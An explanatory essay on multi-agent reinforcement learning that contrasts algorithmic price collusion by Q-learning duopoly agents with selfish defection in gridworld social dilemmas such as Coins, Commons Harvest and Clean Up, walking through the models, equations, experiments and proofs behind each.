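# Why independent learning agents collude in repeated pricing games but defect in gridworld social dilemmas

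## Two kinds of experiment and what each one finds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. If their interests partly clash, an agent can often gain in ways that leave the group worse off, and many researchers have studied whether agents that pursue only their own reward will end up doing that.

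Two lines of this research seem to disagree. Economists have simulated markets in which simple learning agents set the prices. The agents often settle well above the competitive price, which helps the sellers and hurts their customers, though nobody programmed them to coordinate and they cannot exchange messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Computer scientists have put learning agents into gridworlds, small tile-based video games in which the players might share an orchard or a river. Agents that learn only from their own reward usually strip the orchard bare and leave cleaning the river to others. For the sellers, keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection, so selfish learning appears to produce cooperation in the market and defection in the gridworld.

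One explanation is that agents in a pricing game can learn to reward and punish each other. Another is that they have no such strategy, and prices stay high because they stop trying lower ones. A third is that cooperation may be harder to discover and enforce in gridworlds. The two kinds of experiment differ in so many ways at once that choosing among these explanations requires knowing fairly exactly how each kind works.

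### Repeated games and independent learners

In economics, a game is a situation in which each player picks an action and the payoffs depend on everyone's actions. A repeated game repeats one round, called the stage game, with the same players, so they can react to earlier rounds. The stage game is stationary if its payoffs never change. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

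When the players are sellers, two prices serve as landmarks. If every seller charges the one-shot Nash price in a single round, none of them could have earned more by charging something else. The joint-monopoly price is what a single owner of all the firms would choose, because it makes their combined profit as large as possible. Researchers report results as positions between the two. The price index is 0 when the average price equals the Nash price and 1 when it equals the monopoly price. The profit gain does the same for profit:

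$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ the one-shot Nash profit and $\pi^M$ the profit at the joint-monopoly price.

Agents can score well above 0 without making a mistake. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, including some that beat the one-shot outcome for everyone. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) discuss the theorem in their survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* and note that the literature still uses the stage game's equilibrium as its baseline. The score alone therefore can't distinguish agents that reached an equilibrium of the repeated game from agents that failed to learn how to compete.

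An independent learner learns only from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a form of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. To each agent, the environment seems to keep changing as the others learn. An independent learner can still observe its rival's last action, as it does in the pricing experiments, but it treats that action like any other feature of its environment.

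The pricing literature mostly uses tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one cell for every pair of state $s$ (what it currently observes) and action $a$ (what it might do). The cell holds $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of all the reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. After each action the agent corrects the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s_{t+1},a')\right]$$

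The term in brackets is the new evidence, which is the reward just received, $\pi_t$, plus the agent's highest value estimate for the state it is now in. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that arrives one period later. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Each update changes only one cell, so learning is slow, and an estimate can become outdated if the agent stops trying the corresponding action.

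For that reason the agent has to explore. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest value most of the time and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, called the exploration rate. A researcher can hold this rate fixed or let it shrink during training.

Recent gridworld work mostly uses policy gradient methods. There is no table of values to pick the best entry from. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ takes in the observation $o$ and puts out a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. Training then pushes the weights along

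$$A(o,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

where $A(o,a)$ measures how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. Actions that beat expectations become more probable and disappointing ones less so. The popular variant PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far one round of updates can shift the probabilities. It also commonly adds an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action somewhat random, and this does the work that the exploration rate does in Q-learning.

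The remaining definition is that of a social dilemma. Take two players who can each cooperate or defect, and write $R$ for the payoff when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ for a player who defects against a cooperator and $S$ for the cooperator on the receiving end. Leibo and colleagues list the conditions:

1. $R > P$ and $R > S$, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and exploitation by a defector.
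2. $2R > T + S$, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
3. $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both. Greed tempts a player to exploit a cooperator; fear makes it defect to avoid exploitation.

Cooperating is a single move in a matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a pattern of behaviour over hundreds of steps in a gridworld. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation and defection are policies (rules that map observations to actions), and their long-run returns satisfy the same inequalities as the payoffs in a matrix-game dilemma. To check a given game, Leibo and colleagues sort trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measure of behaviour, such as how often a player fires a beam at its rival. They then match these policies against each other and use the resulting returns as the four payoffs.

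### The pricing duopoly

The experiment to which later work on pricing agents keeps returning comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and customers divide themselves between the two products and an outside option, which amounts to buying neither. The demand for product $i$ follows the logit formula

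$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{2} e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is firm $i$'s price, $a_i$ is its product's quality and $a_0$ is the appeal of the outside option. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to customers. As $\mu$ approaches 0, the products become perfect substitutes. Firm $i$ earns $(p_i - c_i)\,q_i$ per period, where $c_i$ is its cost per unit. In the baseline, both firms have $c_i = 1$ and $a_i = 2$, with $a_0 = 0$ and $\mu = 1/4$.

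With these numbers the one-shot Nash price is about 1.473 and the joint-monopoly price about 1.925, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, report from their reconstruction of the same market. It is worth putting both prices through the formula. If both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns about 0.337 per period. If both charge the Nash price, each earns about 0.223. If one charges the Nash price while the other holds out at the monopoly price, the cheaper firm earns about 0.368 and the other about 0.118. These four payoffs satisfy every condition in the list above, greed and fear included. So the duopoly, cut down to two prices, is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the contrast with gridworlds can't come from a lack of temptation on the pricing side. (The temptation is modest, though. The undercutter gains about 9 per cent at that price, and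 some 22 per cent if it picks the most profitable undercut, near 1.66.)

The agents choose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, a range that runs from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 actions in each, a table of 3,375 cells per firm. The discount factor is 0.95, so a steady profit forever is worth twenty times one period's profit. Calvano and colleagues initialize the table with the values that would be correct if the rival priced at random.

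Suppose both agents have settled on a price that earns each of them 0.32 per period, so keeping that price is worth 0.32 / 0.05 = 6.4. One agent tries a price cut whose cell holds a value of 6.5, and earns 0.35 that period. If the best value in the next state is 6.0, the update moves the cell toward 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.05. With a learning rate of 0.15, the first try lowers the cell to about 6.43 and the second to about 6.38, and the agent then prefers to keep its price. If the best value in the next state is still 6.4, the update moves the cell toward 6.43 instead, and the agent continues to prefer the cut. The cut earns the same immediate profit in both cases, so the different outcomes come from the value the agent assigns to the next state.

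The exploration rate is $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$, which starts at 1 (purely random play) and decays towards zero. In Calvano and colleagues' representative experiment, $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$. The agents still act at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and less than 2 per cent of the time after a million. Over the whole run, an agent visits each cell about 20 times through random exploration alone. Training stops once neither agent's preferred action has changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all runs meet this criterion, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods depending on how much the agents explore. Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single agent in an unchanging environment (under certain conditions), but with two learners each agent's environment changes whenever the other's policy does,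 and no general proof of convergence exists.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a 100 × 100 grid. Across that grid the average profit gain lies between 70 and 90 per cent. In the representative experiment it is 84.9 per cent, which means that two agents that know nothing about the market and can't communicate capture that share of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make.

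About 64 per cent of sessions end with constant prices, but the two firms' constant prices are the same in only 28 per cent of sessions. Sessions without constant prices end in cycles, mostly of length two. In about half of all sessions, each agent's behaviour is an exact best response to the other's along the path they actually follow, and agents that fall short of this usually do so by very little. Adding firms reduces the profit gain, to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to learned punishment, mainly because of a forced-deviation test, in which they make one trained agent cut its price and record how the rival responds.

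The prices replicate well, whatever their cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million steps each and found a mean price index of 0.668, with a standard deviation of 0.184. Unlike the original protocol, theirs fixes the length of training and restarts the market from random prices every 10,000 steps. They also trained five pairs under the original rules as a check.

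The replication's 0.668 is a price index and the original's 0.849 is a profit gain, so the two aren't directly comparable. An index of 0.668 corresponds to an average price of about 1.775. If both firms charge exactly that, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.322, which is a profit gain of roughly 0.87. Profit is nearly flat close to the monopoly price, so firms that raise prices only two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level still earn most of the extra profit. The conversion is rough, because real pairs scatter around the average, but it gives the replication about the same profit gain as the original.

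### Three gridworlds

DeepMind's Melting Pot is the standard collection of gridworlds for this kind of question. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) describes more than 50 games that share most of their mechanics. A player sees only an 11 × 11 window of tiles, covering nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side, as an image of 88 × 88 pixels. It can step in four directions and turn left or right, and some games add further actions. Training on these games takes a lot of computation, so *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) reimplements nine of them to run on graphics processors. Its versions keep the 11 × 11 window but replace the pixels with a grid of numbers, one code per type of object. Three of the nine games are most relevant here.

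In Coins, two players share a room where coins appear at random, each equally likely to match either player's colour. Picking up any coin earns a player 1. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Each player earns the most by taking every coin, but if both take every coin they can, the gains and losses cancel and both average zero. In Melting Pot 2.0, an episode (one play-through, after which the map resets) lasts at least 300 steps and then ends at a random time. Players need only the six movement actions.

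In the SocialJax version of Commons Harvest, seven players collect apples worth 1 each. The chance that an apple grows back on each step depends on how many other apples remain within two tiles. It is 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none, so a patch that loses its last apple stays empty for the rest of the episode. The Open variant has no inner walls, so anyone can reach any patch and take the apples that another player leaves. In the Closed variant, the apples are in rooms with a single entrance, which a player can guard with a beam that sends intruders back to a starting point. Melting Pot episodes run to 1,000 steps unless a game specifies otherwise, according to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), which uses the same suite.

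Clean Up also has seven players and apples worth 1, but the apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a river, and past a threshold they stop growing. Players have an extra action that removes a little pollution from the tiles just in front of them. To use it they must leave the orchard, and anyone can collect the apples that grow as a result. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 50 steps. In SocialJax, an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The river stays clean for the first 50, and after that each step has a 50% chance of polluting one more tile.

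Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents on these games in two ways. With individual reward, each agent receives only what it earns. With common reward, all agents receive the group's total, so none has a reason to exploit the others. Comparing the two isolates the effect of selfishness, since the game and the algorithm stay the same. They also recorded a measure of behaviour for each game, which the table below lists with the mean returns.

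| Game | Return, individual reward | Return, common reward | Behaviour measure | Individual | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 | Coins collected of own colour | 101 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | Apples left on the map | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | River tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 |

In the Coins row, selfish agents pick up 101 coins of their own colour and end with a return of 39. Each coin of the wrong colour gains the pair 1 and loses it 2, a net loss of 1, so they must have taken about 62 of those. That makes 163 coins in total, almost exactly as many as the common-reward agents collect. The selfish agents are therefore competent at collecting coins, but they have learned to take some that they should leave, though their own colour still makes up well over half of the total. In Harvest, the selfish agents leave less than one apple unpicked. In Clean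 Up, they clean so little that practically nothing grows and everyone gets nothing.

Other gridworld results are broadly similar. Agapiou and colleagues trained three algorithms for a billion steps per agent, and in Clean Up only the versions rewarded for the group's average return did significantly better than random play. Across the whole suite, however, these prosocial versions did worse than the selfish ones, probably because a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped.

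The degree of defection varies between games. In Coop Mining, a SocialJax game in which players can dig iron alone or gold together, selfish agents score 446 and agents trained on a common reward score 726, a much smaller gap than in the three games in the table. Conditions within a game also matter. Leibo and colleagues had earlier studied Gathering, a two-player game in which players collect apples and can hit each other with a beam. Independent learners became aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit kept the rival out of play for long, and much less so when apples were plentiful. Selfish agents defect in the three games in the table, but it would be too strong to say that they always defect in gridworlds.

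In Clean Up, the agents did better under reward exchange than under common reward. Reward exchange, in which each agent passes on part of its reward and keeps the rest, gave the highest score, 1,780.

The two literatures also use different benchmarks for success. The pricing studies compare their agents with an equilibrium computed from the demand formula. The equilibrium of Clean Up can't be computed that way, so Guo and colleagues compare selfish agents with agents trained to cooperate. Coins is simple enough that its returns can be roughly converted to a scale like the profit gain. Mutual defection returns 0 and mutual cooperation about 164, so a return of 39 is a gain of about 0.24. The pricing agents' gain is 0.85, so the contrast remains when both are measured on similar scales, at least in this game.

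### What differs between the two settings

Some agents described as "independent" share what they learn. The main SocialJax training curves come from agents that share one neural network, which controls all the players and is trained on everyone's experience. Each player still acts on its own view and, under individual reward, learns from its own payoff, but an update from one player's experience changes the policy they all use. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks and found essentially identical learning curves, so the sharing probably does not cause the defection. In the pricing experiments, Calvano and colleagues give each firm its own Q-table, but some theoretical work on Q-learning in repeated games uses one table for both players. This simplifies the mathematics, but an agent playing against a copy of itself always has the same value estimates as its rival,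 so a proof for that case may not hold for two agents with separate tables.

Discussions of the contrast tend to cite six features: the size of the game, whether agents can see their rivals, whether they can tell who caused a loss, whether the game itself changes, how long training lasts, and how much of the payoff is chance. The number of players, the learning algorithm, and whether exploration dies out also differ, and can matter just as much. The pricing duopoly has two players, while Harvest and Clean Up have seven, and the pricing agents' profit gain drops by about a third when the number of firms rises from two to four. Exploration dies out in the pricing experiments but not in the gridworlds. The PPO settings that Guo and colleagues list for Clean Up keep the entropy bonus at 0.01, with no schedule for removing it. Exploration also continued in older gridworld work with Q-learning.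 Leibo and colleagues used deep Q-networks, in which a neural network replaces the table, and lowered the exploration rate from 1 only to 0.1, so during training each agent still faced a rival that made one move in ten at random.

| Feature | Pricing duopoly of Calvano and colleagues | Gridworlds of Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the state and action spaces | 225 states and 15 actions, 3,375 table cells | An 11 × 11 window of coded tiles, far too many combinations for a table; six movements, plus cleaning and a beam in Clean Up |
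| Visibility of rivals | Complete: both firms' last prices are the state | Partial: only players inside the window |
| Attribution of losses | One rival, whose last price is on record | One possible culprit in Coins; six in Harvest and Clean Up, often out of view |
| Stationarity of the game | Same stage game every period; only the rival's behaviour changes | Apples and pollution change with play, and the map resets after each episode |
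| Training length | About 400,000 to several million periods | 300 million steps for Clean Up, in 1,000-step episodes |
| Determinism | Prices fix profits exactly; exploration is the main source of chance | Coins, apple regrowth and pollution are random, and so is the choice of actions |
| Number of players | Two in the baseline | Two in Coins, seven in Harvest and Clean Up |
| Learning algorithm | Tabular Q-learning, one table per firm | PPO with a neural network, which the players share in the main curves |
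| Does exploration stop? | Yes, the rate decays towards zero | No, the entropy bonus stays on |

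## First view: pricing games let agents learn to reward and punish

In the pricing duopoly, each agent knows what its only rival charged in the previous period, and the two meet under the same payoffs for hundreds of thousands of periods. On the first view, this distinguishes the market from the gridworld. An agent can respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. If the rival loses more from that response than it gained from its own cut, it does better by keeping its price high, so two selfish learners can end up cooperating. Responding to a defection in this way is much harder in a gridworld, so selfish learning there ends in defection.

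### When punishment makes cooperation pay

The patience players need for punishment to work depends on the payoffs and on the punishment. For example, two players might repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma forever, discounting payoffs by a factor $\delta$ per round. In each round, both earn 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator 0.

Suppose both follow grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. A player that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, which is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. A player that defects now earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays if

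$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, is more forgiving. The player repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 4 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. If two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects once, the defector earns 4 and defects again, while the other player earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then defect and earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The defector earns $4 + \delta$ over these two rounds, compared with $3 + 3\delta$ from cooperating, and play is the same from the third round on. Cooperating is therefore strictly better when $\delta > 1/2$.

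Pavlov requires more patience than grim trigger because its punishment lasts only one round. With two rounds of punishment, the threshold would fall to about 0.37. But learning agents explore, so sooner or later one of them defects at random, and under grim trigger that ends cooperation for good.

Punishment can work in the same way in games with many actions. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) restates the economist Dilip Abreu's general condition that the most a player can gain by deviating once must be no larger than the discounted loss from the punishment that follows. The condition must also hold during the punishment, because the threat is not credible if the punisher would do better by ignoring the deviation.

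In the pricing duopoly with the demand formula given earlier, the best undercut from the joint-monopoly price adds about 0.074 to a firm's profit for one period. If both firms then charge the Nash price forever, the firm earns about 0.114 less in every later period than it would at the monopoly price. Grim trigger therefore sustains the monopoly price if $\delta$ is at least 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.114), or roughly 0.39. Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 0.4. Their agents have a discount factor of 0.95, well above that, so collusion can be an equilibrium, but it isn't guaranteed, because pricing competitively in every period is also an equilibrium at any discount factor.

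### The forced price cut

To find out whether their agents had learned to punish, Calvano and colleagues intervened in the market after training had finished. They did this for all 1,000 sessions of their representative experiment:

1. Both agents start from the prices they have settled on and follow the strategies they have learned.
2. For one period, the experimenters force one agent to charge the price that maximises its immediate profit, given what the rival is charging. The rival does not know this is coming and charges its usual price.
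3. From the next period on, the forced agent is free again. Both agents follow their learned strategies, and the experimenters record the prices.

On average, the rival cuts its price as soon as it can see the deviation. The deviating agent also prices low in that period, even though its rival's last price was high. This suggests that the deviating agent's value table already reflects the coming price war. Prices then rise gradually and in most cases return to their old level within five to seven periods.

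For example, suppose both agents have settled on 1.78, one of the more common outcomes. If one is forced to cut its price by any amount, the other lowers its own by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. That is still above the Nash price of 1.473, so the punishment is milder than it could be. Under the demand formula, each firm earns about 0.323 per period at 1.78. The best one-period undercut, at about 1.60, raises a firm's profit to 0.355, a gain of 0.032. When both firms price near 1.54, each earns 0.250, a loss of 0.073. The firm that undercut therefore loses about twice as much in the first period of punishment as it gained, and it loses more while prices slowly recover.

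Calvano and colleagues find that the price cut is unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. On average it lowers the deviating agent's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent. Since those discounted profits are worth twenty periods of profit, the loss is well over half of one period's profit.

The response to small price cuts suggests that the agents punish them, rather than that prices simply drift back to their long-run level. After a small forced cut, both agents set prices below the cut price in the next period, whereas prices drifting back would rise. Across the full grid of learning and exploration rates, harsher punishment also goes with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

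In 92 per cent of sessions, the agents also return to their usual prices from all 225 possible pairs of last prices. Grim trigger never appears, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to exploration. Under that strategy, one random price cut during training would have trapped both agents in a long price war until further exploration by both happened to end it.

Unlike the textbook strategies, the agents' learned responses are very rarely optimal in every possible state, as a fully credible threat would require. The average shortfall over all states is below 2 per cent of the achievable value, so the threats are only slightly flawed. This does not show that punishment keeps the prices up, and later audits, including *Artificial Collusion*, dispute that Q-learning's behaviour amounts to autonomous collusion in practice.

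### Taking away patience or memory

If punishment sustains the high prices, they should fall when punishment can't work. Calvano and colleagues tested this by making the agents less patient. An agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the current period, so no future price war can deter it.

The average profit gain falls smoothly as the discount factor declines, from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at a discount factor of 0.35. Even the 16 per cent overstates the collusion, because the exact Nash price isn't among the 15 available prices, and agents that choose the nearest price above it would show a profit gain of about 12 per cent.

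When the discount factor falls below 0.35, the profit gain rises again slightly, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues believe this happens because the discount factor also affects how quickly new rewards displace old estimates. This complicates the test, because lowering the discount factor changes the learning process along with the incentives. The profit gain also starts to decline well before the discount factor falls to the threshold of about 0.4. That may be because the agents learn punishments milder than grim trigger, which deter only more patient agents.

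Removing the agents' memory is a cleaner test, since an agent that can't condition its price on its rival's last price can't punish at all. Calvano and colleagues report that such agents earn only slightly more than they would anyway because the price grid is coarse. The agents price roughly competitively when competition is the only equilibrium, they argue, so agents that price high in the full game must have learned a more sophisticated strategy.

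The argument assumes that memoryless agents price competitively, but they don't always do so. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) studies Q-learners with no memory and a constant exploration rate, which the firms choose in advance. He proves that in every equilibrium of that choice, both firms earn more than the one-shot Nash payoff. High payoffs alone are therefore weak evidence of punishment, and the response to a forced price cut is stronger evidence.

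Calvano and colleagues also took agents that had finished training, gave them new partners and turned exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Each agent had evidently learned to coordinate with its own partner's strategy, but this result does not show whether the strategies deter price cuts.

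### When the firms take turns

In Calvano and colleagues' market, both firms set prices at the same time. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) has two Q-learning firms take turns instead. Each firm's price stays fixed while the other moves, and the firm whose turn it is sees only its rival's current price. Klein argues that this is closer to real markets, where two programs are unlikely to update at the same instant. The agents also need no record of past prices, because they react only to the rival's current price, which still affects their profits.

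When the firms have only a few prices to choose from, they often reach collusive equilibria, and Klein finds that rewards and punishments sustain them. With more prices, the firms increasingly fall into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one returns to a high price and the undercutting starts again. Average prices in these cycles are above the competitive level, but the cycles are generally not equilibria, so an agent could do better by changing its behaviour.

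The few-price result shows that punishment can also emerge when firms take turns setting prices, but taking turns may make coordination easier. Calvano and colleagues point out that a firm that has to hold its price for a while is in effect committing to it, and that both theory and experiments with people suggest commitment helps firms coordinate. The cycles are a reason for caution about the first view, because they show Q-learners earning more than competitive profits without playing an equilibrium strategy.

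### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues take their definition of collusion from Joseph Harrington, an economist who works on cartels. It requires a reward-punishment scheme that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level. Economists don't count high prices alone as collusion. Collusion that fits Harrington's definition is genuine, whereas it is spurious when prices are high because the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut.

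Calvano and colleagues illustrate the difference with an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, whose Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. The firms produced less than the Nash quantity, which raises prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output fell even further when the firms had no memory and no concern for the future, conditions that make punishment impossible or useless. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the firms may simply have failed to learn the best strategy.

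The distinction matters for policy because a firm would probably replace an algorithm that forgoes a lot of profit. It matters equally for the contrast with gridworlds. If collusion is genuine, the agents cooperate because the game makes cooperation rational, and one should look to the gridworld's structure to explain why they defect there. If collusion is spurious, the explanation lies in how the agents learn.

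Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' 2023 follow-up, *Algorithmic Collusion*, connects the distinction to exploration. It responds to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on algorithms that update only the price they have just tried. According to the paper, those algorithms differ from earlier ones because they explore mechanically rather than at random. An agent that explores mechanically never picks a price by chance. It starts with value estimates that are too high, so each price it tries earns less than expected and it moves on to the next. Calvano and colleagues maintain that with random exploration, agents that update one price at a time do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

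### From always defecting to Pavlov

Simulations can show that agents learned to punish, but they don't explain why learning should lead there. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), with Calvano among the co-authors, prove that it can in a much simpler game. Two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma and remember only the last round. Both use one shared Q-table, an arrangement known as self-play. Four strategies matter:

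| Strategy | After both cooperated | After one defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

Always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov can each be a resting point of learning, meaning that the strategy generates the same values that produce it. Lose-shift and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, cannot. Pavlov is a resting point only if exploration is rare enough and the discount factor exceeds the threshold derived above. In general, that threshold is the gain from defecting while the other agent cooperates, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

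By the theorem, agents that begin by always defecting will learn Pavlov if their initial values are optimistic for the right state-action pairs. For example, with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.6, mutual defection forever is worth 1/0.4 = 2.5 and mutual cooperation forever is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5. $Q(DD, C)$ is the value of cooperating after both players defected, and the other entries follow the same notation. The table starts with $Q(DD,D) = 5$, $Q(DD,C) = 4$, $Q(CC,D) = 7$ and $Q(CC,C) = 6$, and defection also starts with the higher value after one player cooperated and the other defected. The agents do not explore.

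1. Both agents defect, round after round. Only $Q(DD,D)$ changes, and it sinks from 5 towards 2.5. When it drops below 4, cooperating after mutual defection has the higher value, and the strategy becomes lose-shift.
2. The agents now alternate. They cooperate after mutual defection and defect after mutual cooperation. $Q(CC,D)$ falls from 7 towards about 4.4, which is what defecting is worth in this alternation. When it drops below 6, cooperating after mutual cooperation has the higher value, and the strategy becomes Pavlov.
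3. Both agents cooperate every round. $Q(CC,C)$ rises from 6 towards 7.5, and no other value overtakes it.

The theorem's assumptions ensure that each step leads to the next. In this example, $Q(DD,C)$ must lie between 2.5 and 4.375, and $Q(CC,C)$ must lie between 4.375 and 7.5 and exceed $Q(DD,D)$. If $Q(DD,C)$ started below 2.5, defecting would never look worse than cooperating, and the agents would defect forever. If $Q(CC,C)$ started below 4.375, they would keep alternating. If it started above 7.5, it would fall as they cooperated, and they could stop cooperating. The theorem also requires mutual defection in the last round before learning begins.

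Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore. If the exploration rate and the learning rate are small enough, the agents reach a cooperative strategy with high probability, within a number of rounds proportional to one over the learning rate. The formal statement allows the agents to end at lose-shift as well as Pavlov. The proof bounds how often the agents explore and shows that so few random moves are unlikely to change the sequence of strategies they would have learned without exploration.

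### What the theorem leaves open

The shared table matters a great deal here because, without exploration, two agents that use the same table and start from mutual defection always make the same move. Neither ever defects while the other cooperates, so neither experiences exploitation or punishment, and the table's initial rule to defect after unequal moves is never tested. In effect, a single table chooses for both players, and it learns that moving together from defection to cooperation earns more reward.

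The three steps don't use the condition that the discount factor exceeds 1/2. With suitable starting values they also work at 0.3, where defecting against a Pavlov player is profitable. The agents would still cooperate, because neither ever tries defecting alone. The condition matters once agents explore, because they can then discover when defecting alone is profitable. So the theorem shows that agents can learn a punishing strategy, but the threat of punishment doesn't lead them to it.

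Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis, since their proofs depend on it. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which agents with separate tables switch between strategies but play Pavlov most often on average. These simulations give the first view some support but don't prove it.

Their experiments also use payoffs that favour cooperation. Mutual cooperation yields 3.6, defecting alone yields 3.8, and mutual defection yields 2, so an agent gains only 0.2 by defecting on a cooperator. With these payoffs, Pavlov requires a discount factor above just 0.125. In the pricing duopoly, deterring the best undercut at the monopoly price with a single period at the Nash price would require a discount factor of about 0.65. In tests of tabular Q-learning with 100 runs for each pair of settings, lower exploration and learning rates made cooperation more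 likely. At an exploration rate of 0.2, the agents never cooperated.

The experiment with a small deep Q-network gives better evidence that agents can learn to punish. Bertrand and colleagues first trained the network against an opponent that moved at random, which left it defecting in every situation. They then let it play against itself while the exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Over five runs, the agents first began to cooperate after being exploited, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation. At around iteration 6,000, they began to punish exploitation by defecting, which completed the Pavlov strategy. They learned to punish because exploration exposed them to unequal moves. However, the two copies shared one network, and the game had only two actions and four states.

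An agent that has learned against a random opponent has optimistic values, higher than mutual defection justifies, because the opponent often cooperated. Calvano and colleagues start their pricing agents with such values. They also tried others, including the values that would be correct if the rival always charged the Nash price, and the profit gain stayed well above 70 per cent. Optimistic starting values therefore don't seem necessary for collusion in the pricing game, where agents explore randomly for a long time.

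### What a punisher needs

The incentive condition and the experiments together suggest four requirements for an agent that is to deter defection:

1. It must be able to see that someone has deviated.
2. It must know who did it, or at least be able to direct the punishment at the right player.
3. Punishing must be cheap enough that it prefers to carry out the threat.
4. Cooperation must be able to resume afterwards, or a single random move can ruin the arrangement permanently.

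The pricing duopoly meets all of them. The rival's last price is in the state, and there is only one rival. Matching a rival's price cut punishes the rival and also earns more than keeping the price high. With the rival at 1.54, a firm that stays at 1.78 earns about 0.19, while a firm that matches the cut earns 0.25. Returning to high prices is easy too, because a price cut doesn't change the payoffs available in the next period.

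Most of this is missing in Commons Harvest. A player sees only nearby tiles, and an empty patch doesn't show who took the last apple. With seven players, an agent that retaliates by over-harvesting hurts five innocent players as well as the culprit. The retaliation may also be irreversible, since a stripped patch doesn't recover within the episode. In Clean Up, an agent that stops cleaning also punishes everyone. Cooperation could resume there because the river can be cleaned again, but only if enough players return to cleaning.

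Agents in Clean Up and in the Closed version of Harvest can use beams to punish specific agents. But this takes time they could spend collecting apples, and they still have to know which agent to hit.

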